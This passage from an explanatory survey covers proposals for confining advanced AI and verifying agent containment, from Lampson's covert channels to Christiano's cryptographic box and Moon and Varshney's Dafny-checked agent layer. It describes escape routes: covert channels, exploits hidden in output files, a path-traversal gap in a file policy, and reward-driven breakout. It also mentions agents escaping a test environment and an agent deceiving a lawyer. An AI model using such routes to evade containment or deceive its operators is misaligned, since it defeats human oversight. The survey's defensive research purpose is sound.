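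Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, countries would have to report their chips, and intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for unreported ones. They would trace sales through the supply chain, monitor electricity use, encourage whistleblowers and demand inspections of suspicious sites. The proposal includes intelligence agencies from the start, whereas the IAEA had kept its distance from them until Iraq. The electricity supply at Tarmiya suggests that monitoring power could help find a large site.

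It would help much less with a small one. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw roughly 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, the group would need about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. A government could finish sooner by spreading a training run over dozens of small sites, and investigators would then depend mainly on records of who had bought the chips. Those records should be good for new chips, because few companies can make them. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to find.

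Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They think their plan would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with a given amount. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, since the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall every year. The chip supply could also become less concentrated, which would make chips harder to track. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and governments don't yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

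The proposal also bans some research into better algorithms, since a government could otherwise make its models more capable without exceeding the computing limit. This ban may be the hardest part of the proposal to verify. Albright called the monitoring imposed on Iraq the most stringent nuclear inspection programme ever, but it wasn't designed to find theoretical studies or small-scale laboratory research.

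## Proposals to confine an advanced AI

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would stop governments and companies from building a dangerous AI. Other researchers have asked whether, if somebody builds one anyway, its operators could run it in a closed environment and get some use out of it there without letting it affect anything else. This is called boxing, confinement or containment. The best-known proposals appeared between 2010 and 2021. Most concern a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, so the researchers had no such system to test them on.

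### Lampson's confinement problem

The general problem is much older. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. If the program calculates tax bills, for example, the customer wants to be sure that it won't report their income to whoever wrote it.

Lampson listed ways the program might leak the data. It could save the data in a file that its owner can read, or hide it in the invoice for its services, perhaps in the last digits of the price. It could lock and unlock a shared file in a pattern while the owner's program keeps trying to open it. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which would make another program on the same machine speed up and slow down. That program could read the changes as ones and zeros. Lampson called this effect on the machine's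 load a covert channel. Researchers now also use the term for signals sent through the fan noise and indicator lights of air-gapped computers.

The strictest remedy is to forbid the program to call on any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so Lampson also proposed a looser rule that lets the customer control everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. A fixed price would prevent leaks through the invoice, and a fixed running time would hide how long the calculation took. But customers can control only the channels they know about, and an advanced AI might be better at finding the others than the people confining it.

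### Oracles and useful answers

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines an *oracle*, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The boundary is the question-and-answer channel. Operators would isolate the hardware and could reset the oracle after each question so that it couldn't build a plan over several conversations. The scheme assumes that people can use the answers safely. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

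Suppose a company asks an oracle for a cancer drug. The oracle replies with a molecule and a recipe, chemists follow the recipe, and thousands of patients take the drug. Only an approved answer has crossed the boundary, but something the AI designed is now in those patients' bodies, and perhaps nobody fully understands what it does.

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this the main argument against boxing. An AI under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but nobody could use it. If its only contact is a woman called Alice, who builds the inventions it describes but doesn't fully understand them, the AI can act on the world through her. In the earlier notation, the box rules out H, in which the AI reaches the world through an unapproved channel, but L, harm that the AI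 brings about, can still happen because people act on what it tells them. A useful answer is therefore an outside route that the operators have opened on purpose, like the invoice in Lampson's example.

How serious this is depends on how well people can check the answers. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an oracle gives the prime factors of a huge number, anyone with a computer can check them by multiplying. Operators can also limit how much information the answers carry. A choice among four options carries two bits, so a thousand such answers carry 250 bytes, about a few sentences of text. That is too little for most drug recipes or computer programs. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, considered such limits effective but thought they would severely reduce an AI's usefulness.

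Even a one-bit answer can do a lot of damage, such as a false "yes" when engineers ask whether a reactor design is safe. The useful-output argument shows that once people act on a boxed AI's answers, their safety depends on how well those answers were checked, though it doesn't show that every use of a boxed AI is dangerous. Checking is likely to be weakest for the inventions people would most want from a superintelligence, because those are the ones no human could produce.

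### Christiano's cryptographic box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed using cryptography to confine a hostile AI, called Hal. Researchers would run Hal entirely under *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and ask it to design a friendly AI.

A simple form of RSA, an older cipher, shows the idea with small numbers. To encrypt a number, cube it and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. Someone who sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. Encrypting 6 also gives 18, so they have multiplied 2 by 3 without decrypting either. RSA allows only multiplication. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, also allows addition, and the two together are enough to run any program.

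Christiano's scheme works roughly as follows:

1. The operators encrypt Hal's program and data.
2. A computer runs the program in encrypted form, so everything Hal works out is encrypted too.
3. Hal submits the code of a new AI to an arbiter, a tamper-proof test that runs inside the same encryption.
4. If the new AI passes, the arbiter deletes Hal and puts the new AI in its place.
5. The new AI sends a single message out, which the operators decrypt.

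This should also close the covert channels that worried Lampson. The computer carries out the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted data contains, so Hal can't signal by increasing the computer's load or running time.

The scheme needs an automatic test that can certify an AI as friendly. Christiano called it optimistic to suppose that such a test exists. If the test has a flaw, Hal could submit a dangerous AI that passes, and the box would release it even though the encryption was never broken.

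Another weak point is the decryption key, because anyone who holds it could also decrypt Hal. Christiano hoped that cryptographers would eventually find a way to destroy the full key and keep a restricted one that opens only a legitimate message. A commenter on the post objected that people had broken, or expected to break, every cipher so far. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* later looked for schemes whose secrecy doesn't depend on a calculation being hard, but these work only on quantum computers.

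Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, returns to the problem of useful output. It imagines a brilliant genie that wants to destroy civilisation but is trapped in a bottle assumed to be secure. The genie can speak only through a filter, which its owner can program to change the messages in any way. The remaining question is whether any filter could make those messages useful.

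### Layers of ordinary security

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy wanted a confinement system that a research team could build with existing tools. It was meant for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can handle most intellectual tasks about as well as people. They expected the first AGIs to appear in experiments.

One of their examples is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest score. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run arbitrary code, and an observant AI might do the same. It could then set the score to 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's memory. If the software that reports the score can handle larger numbers, the AI has a reason to break out of the simulated console as well. It would then have received an enormous reward for each escape and be running code on a real server, even though its only assigned goal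 was to play Mario well.

Babcock and colleagues argued that a container must do more than keep the AI off the internet. It must also prevent the AI from altering the logs, disabling the alarms that would shut it down, leaving data behind for a later test, or rewriting the hardware's built-in software. Cutting the network connection prevents none of these. It also leaves radio emissions as a possible channel for communication, and developers who find the isolation inconvenient may connect something themselves.

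*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) proposes several barriers around the AI, each with known weaknesses. A safe programming language prevents many memory errors, but researchers have used a program written in such a language, running in a web browser, to trigger Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes data in another. Operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines also have bugs, and the paper reports that every major product of these kinds it examined had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years.

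The design assumes that the barriers have different flaws, and that a detector will notice the AI breaking through one barrier before it gets through the next. The 2016 paper described a route that avoids most of the barriers. An AI that produces images could hide an attack in a file, to run when somebody opened it on an ordinary computer outside the confinement. Babcock and colleagues considered such routes more critical to defend than the others because they leave fewer barriers to protect anyone.

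### The evolved radio

The 2017 paper also mentions that an AI might turn ordinary hardware into a radio. Babcock and colleagues thought this might seem unlikely, although a much simpler search process had already built a radio receiver by accident.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate. They used a circuit board on which a computer could set electronic switches to connect transistors in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm tested many arrangements on the real board, scored the output of each, kept the better ones and varied them to make the next generation. The circuits had no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set an oscillator's timing.

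One of the circuits that scored well used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. It picked up oscillating radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, so its output oscillated even though it was not really an oscillator.

The algorithm rewarded any circuit that produced the right output. Nothing in it represented radios or aimed at reaching outside the board, but the real board could receive radio waves, which the experimenters' model of the circuit left out. In a simulation containing only transistors and switches, no circuit could have used them. AI training also selects for results, so a trained system might come to rely on a physical effect that its designers left out of their model, whether or not it has a goal of escaping.

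The experiment doesn't show that an AI could easily get a message out. The circuit only received a signal, which ordinary shielding would have blocked. The algorithm could also rearrange analogue hardware directly and got a score for every attempt, whereas a program on a digital computer has less control over the electronics. But Bird and Layzell could add shielding only once they knew about the radio, which they found by investigating a circuit that worked when it apparently shouldn't have.

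### Turchin's nuclear model

Turchin's *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021) collects more than 50 ideas for confining an AI and arranges them in four levels, modelled on the safety systems of a nuclear power plant.

| Level | Nuclear plant | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel too dilute for a full nuclear explosion | Goals and structure that make failures limited |
| Monitoring | Detectors that trigger emergency control rods | Alarms that stop the AI if it turns against its operators or tries to improve itself |
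| Barriers | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from networks and the outside world |
| Emergency measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

The second level relies on catching what Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*, when an AI that has seemed cooperative begins to work against its owners. Turchin reasoned that an AI can't hide its intentions before it has decided to hide them, so that decision may briefly be visible to a monitor. The interval could be as short as a millisecond, and it is useful only if the monitor can read the AI's thoughts. Turchin acknowledged that the inner workings of most neural networks were opaque.

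If each of the four levels has a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together one time in 10,000. Turchin treated independence as a design requirement, noting that spent fuel at Fukushima was stored in the reactor buildings and so was exposed to the same accident. But he also reported Yudkowsky's objection that a sufficiently powerful AI could get through every level, and added that it might find a way around them all. Against such an AI, four levels might offer little more protection than one, even if each would stop a weaker AI.

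Turchin also suggested using the AI as little as possible. If each answer has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 answers safely is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90 percent. For 10,000 answers it falls to 37 percent, and for 100,000 it is less than one in 20,000. Operators could ask fewer questions by, for example, asking the AI for a specialised program that searches for drugs instead of asking it about each drug.

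Turchin thought the combined measures might hold an AI of roughly human ability, but he didn't expect them to hold a superintelligence. He also thought confinement would inevitably fail if people used it for long enough. He therefore saw the box mainly as a way to stop an AI from improving itself into a superintelligence.

### A sealed room and no reason to leave

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI designed to have no reason to escape. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), chooses actions to earn rewards that a human operator types in. A reward-seeking AI would normally have a reason to seize control of the rewards and of anyone who might interfere.

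In a proposal by Cohen and colleagues, the operator and the computer share a sealed room. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent works in episodes and tries to maximize only its rewards in the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends at once and all its remaining rewards are zero. Anything the agent causes outside therefore comes too late to increase its reward for that episode. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that does not seek power outside the room "unambitious".

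The operator of the proposed room sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. A metal cage blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues thought a country or a large company could afford to build the room.

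They also listed the conditions that the room's secrecy depends on: information can travel only by matter waves such as sound, by pieces of matter, by light or by gravitational waves. The operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes, and can't control the emission of particles that pass through glass. They considered whether the operator could signal by moving around and blocking neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years. The hardest part to secure is the solid support that holds up the inner box, because vibrations can travel through it.

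A physical seal is not enough, because the agent has to learn how its rewards work and could wrongly conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the score the operator types. Somebody might change that number later, so an agent that believed this could have a reason to influence what the operator does after leaving.

Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000 if β is 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion if β is 0.1. A model that follows events outside the room as well as inside should need more memory than one that follows only the room. Their main theorem is that as β approaches zero, the probability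 approaches 1 that the agent will, from some episode onwards, always plan with a harmless model.

The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The paper's only experimental evidence comes from ten simulated control tasks, where AI systems generally needed larger networks for larger environments. The pattern is loose, since two walking tasks with equally large descriptions of the environment needed networks 400 and 1,600 units wide.

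The theorem also doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that they had only informal arguments about the period before that, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, repeats this. They expected the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

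Even if the theorem applies, the agent can still affect the outside world through its answers, because the operator eventually leaves with whatever it has written. The agent earns reward for a solution that convinces the operator, so it has a reason to be correct only where the operator can recognise mistakes. Cohen and colleagues didn't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the error and try again with a better-informed team. That seems reasonable for a faulty mathematical argument, but less so for a drug or widely used software, where the first mistake may do serious harm.

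### Does computability theory rule out containment?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argued that containment is impossible in principle. The proof builds on the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input.

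The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a perfect checker exists that can tell whether any program, given any input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether T stops. Since no method can do that for every T, the perfect checker can't exist.

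The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is harmless. The paper includes a useful comparison with *busy beavers*, small programs that do as much as possible before stopping. It reported that for about 40 five-state programs, nobody had been able to show whether they stop. In 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

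A safety test can also refuse anything it is unsure about. The theorem allows Christiano's arbiter to approve a few AIs that it can prove safe and reject the rest, even if some of those are friendly. This wouldn't count as containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because a successful control strategy must stop harmful actions and allow all others. In reply to the general point, they argued that such restricted methods wouldn't be useful for a superintelligence, which would have to deal with the world's full complexity. That is a strong argument against proving in advance what such an AI will do.

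The theorem has little bearing on whether a sealed boundary will hold. Its proof relies on such a boundary, because the third step requires that T do no harm while it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, is isolated from the external world. Whether a real box is isolated depends on its walls, its wiring and the software at its edge. Engineers choose that software and can keep it simple enough to prove properties of it, as some have done for the boundaries of AI agents. The theorem matters when the operators let an answer out, because no automatic method can correctly sort every possible answer into harmful and harmless.

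### Limits on a superintelligence

A superintelligence would also have to obey mathematics and physics. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarises a 2025 report that Vermeer and Heitzenrater wrote for RAND, an American research institute. They hypothesise that limits on computation, information and physical action could support safeguards that work even against a superintelligence. They don't promise perfect security. They want engineers to treat a superintelligence as an extremely capable attacker whose powers they can describe and plan for.

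In one example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan starts by looking for stored keys and eventually invents new physics. The defenders respond by moving the keys offline, shielding the equipment against radio leaks and adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a *one-time pad*, a truly random key that is as long as the message and that they use only once.

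The one-time pad is the best example supporting the RAND view. In the earlier Wi-Fi example, the encrypted byte was 1B. If the key is 5A, the message is the letter A, and if the key is 59, the message is B. Every other possible byte also has a key that produces it, and all the keys are equally likely. So someone who sees only 1B learns nothing about which letter Alice sent, however intelligent they are.

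Physical limits can help even where they don't stop an attack. An AI that discovers a new channel still has to send a signal through it, and noise limits how much information the signal can carry. The AI also needs time and energy, and each attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. The RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater thought security engineers should aim to make attacks harder, slower and easier to detect in this way. Many writers fear that an AI could manipulate its operators into helping it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater replied that persuasion is uncertain and that sensitive actions can require several people's approval.

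*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that human attackers had already defeated many of the safeguards in the RAND report, as Stuxnet did with air gaps. It also argued that improving security across a country could take years, which would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. The RAND report is largely about protecting infrastructure from an AI that is already trying to attack it, so defenders would have to secure weapons, water supplies, power plants and much else. The commentary still described the potential benefit as large, because such defences would also work against an AI that somebody had released deliberately.

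Stuxnet shows how both sides can be right. The air gap at Natanz probably held, but Stuxnet got in anyway. Similarly, nobody can break a one-time pad, but a thief can photograph the key or read the message over the sender's shoulder. The RAND argument is therefore strongest for narrow tasks with few ways around the defense, such as keeping one message secret, and weakest for preventing a widely used AI from doing any harm.

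### Containment for testing

Some defenders of containment agree that it isn't a long-term solution. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues wanted containers for testing AI systems while researchers worked on more lasting forms of safety, such as building an AI that learns what people value or one that lets its makers correct its mistakes. An AI with both properties wouldn't need a container, but they thought developers were very unlikely to get everything right on the first attempt.

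A container for testing only has to hold for a limited time, and testers can often do without useful inventions. They mainly want to observe the AI, so they can keep its answers inside the laboratory and destroy them afterwards. This weakens the useful-output argument, but the results still influence the decision whether to release the AI. If it behaves well because it recognises the test, its developers may release it themselves. Testing can also be dangerous, because nobody knows how strong a container an AI needs until they have tested it. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

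Developers may not use a good container if it hinders their work too much. Babcock and colleagues distinguished *light* containment, which takes a team little more effort than using another software library, from *medium* containment, which noticeably slows the work, and *heavy* containment, which severely limits what developers can do with the AI. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for existing research and that developers were unlikely to accept more, but they expected an AI that could improve itself to need something stronger.

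*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* was more pessimistic. Companies were training AI on computers connected to the internet, letting it run code and giving it access to people's email, because a more useful product earns more money. A company that boxed its AI tightly would risk losing business to one that didn't. A more secure box would solve this problem only if it were also cheap and easy to work with, or if a government required every company to use one.

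## A machine-checked containment layer for AI agents

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out tasks with other software, for example by reading files, running searches or sending email. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called an *agentic framework* reads the text and carries out the actions it specifies. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proposed proving that this program follows fixed rules whatever the model outputs. The older box designs tried to cut an AI off from the world, whereas this layer lets an agent keep its tools and limits how it can use them.

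Most other ways of making agents safe depend on the model. Developers train it to behave well, read its reasoning or test it with hostile prompts, but nobody can prove that the training worked or that the reasoning is honest. An agent's framework is conventional software, and programmers have been proving properties of such software for decades. Moon and Varshney compare their layer to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, whatever the cause.

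### The action interface and the policy

Moon and Varshney worked with PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines with the same basic loop as larger ones such as LangChain. A PocketFlow agent is a diagram of tasks joined by labelled arrows. When a task finishes, it returns an action, and the program follows the arrow labelled with that action to the next task.

The *action interface* is the complete list of what the agent can ask the framework to do. The verified version has four kinds of action, and a model that wants anything else has no way to ask for it. A policy then restricts the actions on the list:

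- The agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, the workspace.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It must stop after a fixed number of steps.

Suppose the workspace is a folder called /work, the only approved tool is send_summary, and the limit is ten steps. The framework lets the agent read /work/contract.txt but rejects a request to read /home/passwords.txt.

### What Moon and Varshney proved

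The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets the programmer's stated conditions for every possible input. The proof represents the model as a procedure with no code inside, specified only as returning some action from the interface. The verifier therefore has to allow for every action, in any order. As a result, the proof holds however the model chooses its actions, even if it is highly capable or malicious.

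The argument has three steps:

1. A simple description of the framework sets out which effects the policy permits. Dafny proves that no sequence of actions makes this simple version break the policy.
2. A more detailed description shows how the framework handles each action. Dafny proves that the two versions start out in agreement, and that whenever the detailed version takes a step, the simple one can take a matching step.
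3. By induction the two never come apart, so the detailed version also keeps to the policy, however long the agent runs.

In symbols, the following holds for every step i:

Π(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>, e<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>i+1</sub>)

Here Π is the policy, s<sub>i</sub> is the state before the step, a<sub>i</sub> is the action the model chose, e<sub>i</sub> is the effect on the outside world, and s<sub>i+1</sub> is the state afterwards.

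Dafny then translates the verified code into Python, and a small piece of connecting code passes it the real model's actions. The theorem provides protection only if everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the interface, a condition that Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. Suppose the code that reads the model's text used Python's `eval` function, which runs text as a program. The model could then delete files before the verified code received any action. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only what happens after the verified code receives an action.

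The trusted computing base therefore includes the code that reads the model's text, the connecting code, the policy, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The theorem also does not cover timing, side channels or hardware faults, and no formal proof connects it to the running Python at those levels. Moon and Varshney recommend running the whole agent in a sandbox as well, to limit the damage from faults beneath the framework.

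### A rule that never applied

Proofs like this normally take specialists a long time, so Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which AI models write them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and the proof. The pipeline hides the code from the model while it writes the safety conditions, because a model with access to the code might just describe what the code does, and the code would automatically satisfy that specification. Before the final verification, the pipeline checks that the Dafny text is valid. It also removes the proof's main supporting conditions and, separately, inserts a plausible error, and the proof must fail each time.

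They tried the pipeline on two agents, one that reads files and one that answers questions from documents it retrieves. Each agent had one run with the code hidden from the model and one with it visible. All four runs ended in a complete proof. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Showing the model the code raised token use by 25 to 56 percent.

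The document agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had entries only for file paths, tool calls and steps. With the code hidden, the model treated each opened document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools covered it. With the code visible, the model left the record of tool calls empty because the template had no proper place for documents. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true only because there were no recorded tool calls to check. Dafny accepted the proof and all three checks passed, even though nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent could open. Moon and Varshney concluded that the pipeline needs another check to detect rules that never apply.

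They describe the guarantee as independent of alignment, meaning it holds whatever the model's goals are. That is true of the agent inside the layer. But an AI wrote part of the specification, and Dafny can't check whether a specification matches what people intended, so a person still has to read it.

None of the four runs tested whether a model could escape containment, but Moon and Varshney fed the finished program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

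### Does the guarantee survive a more capable model?

The paper's central claim is that a more capable model can't defeat the layer through the interface. This is correct because the proof covers every sequence of actions, including any that only a superintelligence would think of. Training and monitoring don't provide this guarantee, since a method that works on one model may fail on its successor. The guarantee is most useful when the interface is narrow. If one approved action runs any command the model types, the proof still holds, but the policy restricts almost nothing.

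Moon and Varshney say the remaining question is whether the running software matches the specification. They point out that this is a property of ordinary code and doesn't get worse with a better model. But a better model is probably more likely to find a mismatch, so the theorem would protect people less even though it was still true. For example, a flaw in the code that reads the model's text could go unnoticed by several models, then allow the first one that notices it to escape.

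The policy can also have gaps. The published theorem requires the path of every file the agent reads to start with the workspace's path. In a file path, two dots usually mean "go up one folder", so if the workspace is /work, the path /work/../home/passwords.txt meets the requirement but leads to a file outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves or rejects the dots first, the agent could read the passwords and the theorem would still hold. A more careful condition would block this well-known trick. Moon and Varshney list an incomplete policy among the ways a deployed system could fail.

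### A permitted action with a bad result

Actions that no reasonable policy would forbid can still cause harm. For example, a company might ask its agent to summarise a supplier's contract, which renews for a year unless the company cancels by 31 March. The agent reads the contract and sends the company's lawyer a summary that gives the date as 31 May. The lawyer trusts the summary and tries to cancel in April, after the contract has renewed.

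| Rule | What the agent did | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Read only inside the workspace | Read /work/contract.txt | Yes |
| Call only approved tools | Called send_summary | Yes |
| Take at most ten steps | Took two | Yes |

In the earlier notation, H is an effect that breaks the policy and L is the cost of another year's service, so L happened without H. The proof doesn't cover the date because the policy checks only which tool the agent called. Moon and Varshney's method also allows rules about the details of an action, so the company could fix the recipient or limit the length of the summary. Enforcing a general rule that summaries must be accurate would require comparing the meaning of two texts, which rules of this kind can't do. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, and leave them to methods that work on the model itself.

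The agent might have made an honest mistake, or it might have wanted the company to pay. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes but could be much better at deceiving the lawyer. The proof doesn't limit such deception.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how well IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar match their specifications. These systems keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers found 16 bugs in them.

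| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide line breaks in its data and make the server run several commands instead of one |
| Specification | 2 | Changing seven lines turned off the protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | After a crash in the prover, a build tool reported that any program had passed |

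The team spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and in everyday use, while the verified ones were research prototypes. Still, the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts of the systems they covered.

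Agent frameworks could have a bug like the one with the line breaks, because they also have to turn untrusted text into commands. Two of the tool faults are even more relevant to Moon and Varshney's work, because their proof follows the style of IronFleet, which used Dafny. The build tool ignored crashes, and Dafny reported no errors when a user interrupted it halfway. The developers fixed both faults. Faults like these are worse than a gap around the proof, because a program that passed verification by mistake may break its guarantee outright.

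IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no shim bugs in it. That result supports using a small framework with a narrow interface.

### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies have found a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in part of the Signal messenger's encryption. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant in the specification of an encryption scheme. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects and also criticised the tool that translates the code for proof.

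In February, Bhargavan (2026) had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, for Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi disputes that with four findings. Bhargavan's account of an older library, HACL*, agrees better with the 2017 study. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with the 135,000 lines produced from verified source.

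*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI that has a machine-checked specification, and compares the running software with that specification on random inputs. Within 188 inputs, the first run exposed a real defect that ordinary tests had missed, at the boundary between two subsystems. The paper reports no disagreements on more than 70,000 inputs, presumably after the repair. Moon and Varshney could test PocketFlow in the same way, though random inputs are a weak substitute for an intelligent attacker.

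AI models are already finding such gaps. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan describes setting a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, a file-compression program that its makers had verified in the language Lean. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program some 105 million times on altered inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program runs on. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive-opening code, which nobody had verified. Gopinathan had removed the proofs beforehand, so the agent didn't know the code had any.

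The security company Trail of Bits found another mismatch in Lean while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. When a program asked for one byte of text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled program gave the whole text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The false proof works only with an option that makes Lean trust its compiler. Moon and Varshney likewise have to trust Dafny's compiler to translate the verified code into Python correctly.

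Proof checkers also have bugs. The July release notes of Lean (2026) describe one that let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. A separate checker, nanoda, didn't share the bug, but a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Checkers have mostly had to deal with honest mistakes, and they need to be more robust if the author of a proof is an AI that may be trying to get a false theorem accepted.

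### Guaranteed safe AI

Containment verification belongs to a wider research programme. Seventeen researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out as *guaranteed safe AI*. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
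- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Moon and Varshney's proof needs almost no world model because it covers nothing outside the framework. Covering the contract example would take a model that includes the lawyer and what happens after the lawyer reads the summary. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about outcomes of this kind. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest level is having no explicit model. Higher levels include learned simulators that nobody can inspect, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models proven to agree with the laws of physics.

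### Is the world model the weak point?

Critics think this moves the hardest problem somewhere else. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that developers would still have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and would rather they spent the time directly on threat modelling. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions.

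Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model has a probability of at least 0.999<sup>n</sup> of being safe in reality over n steps. The risk builds up as it did with Turchin's repeated questions. The calculation is sound, but somebody has to justify the 0.1 percent, which is difficult for errors nobody has thought of.

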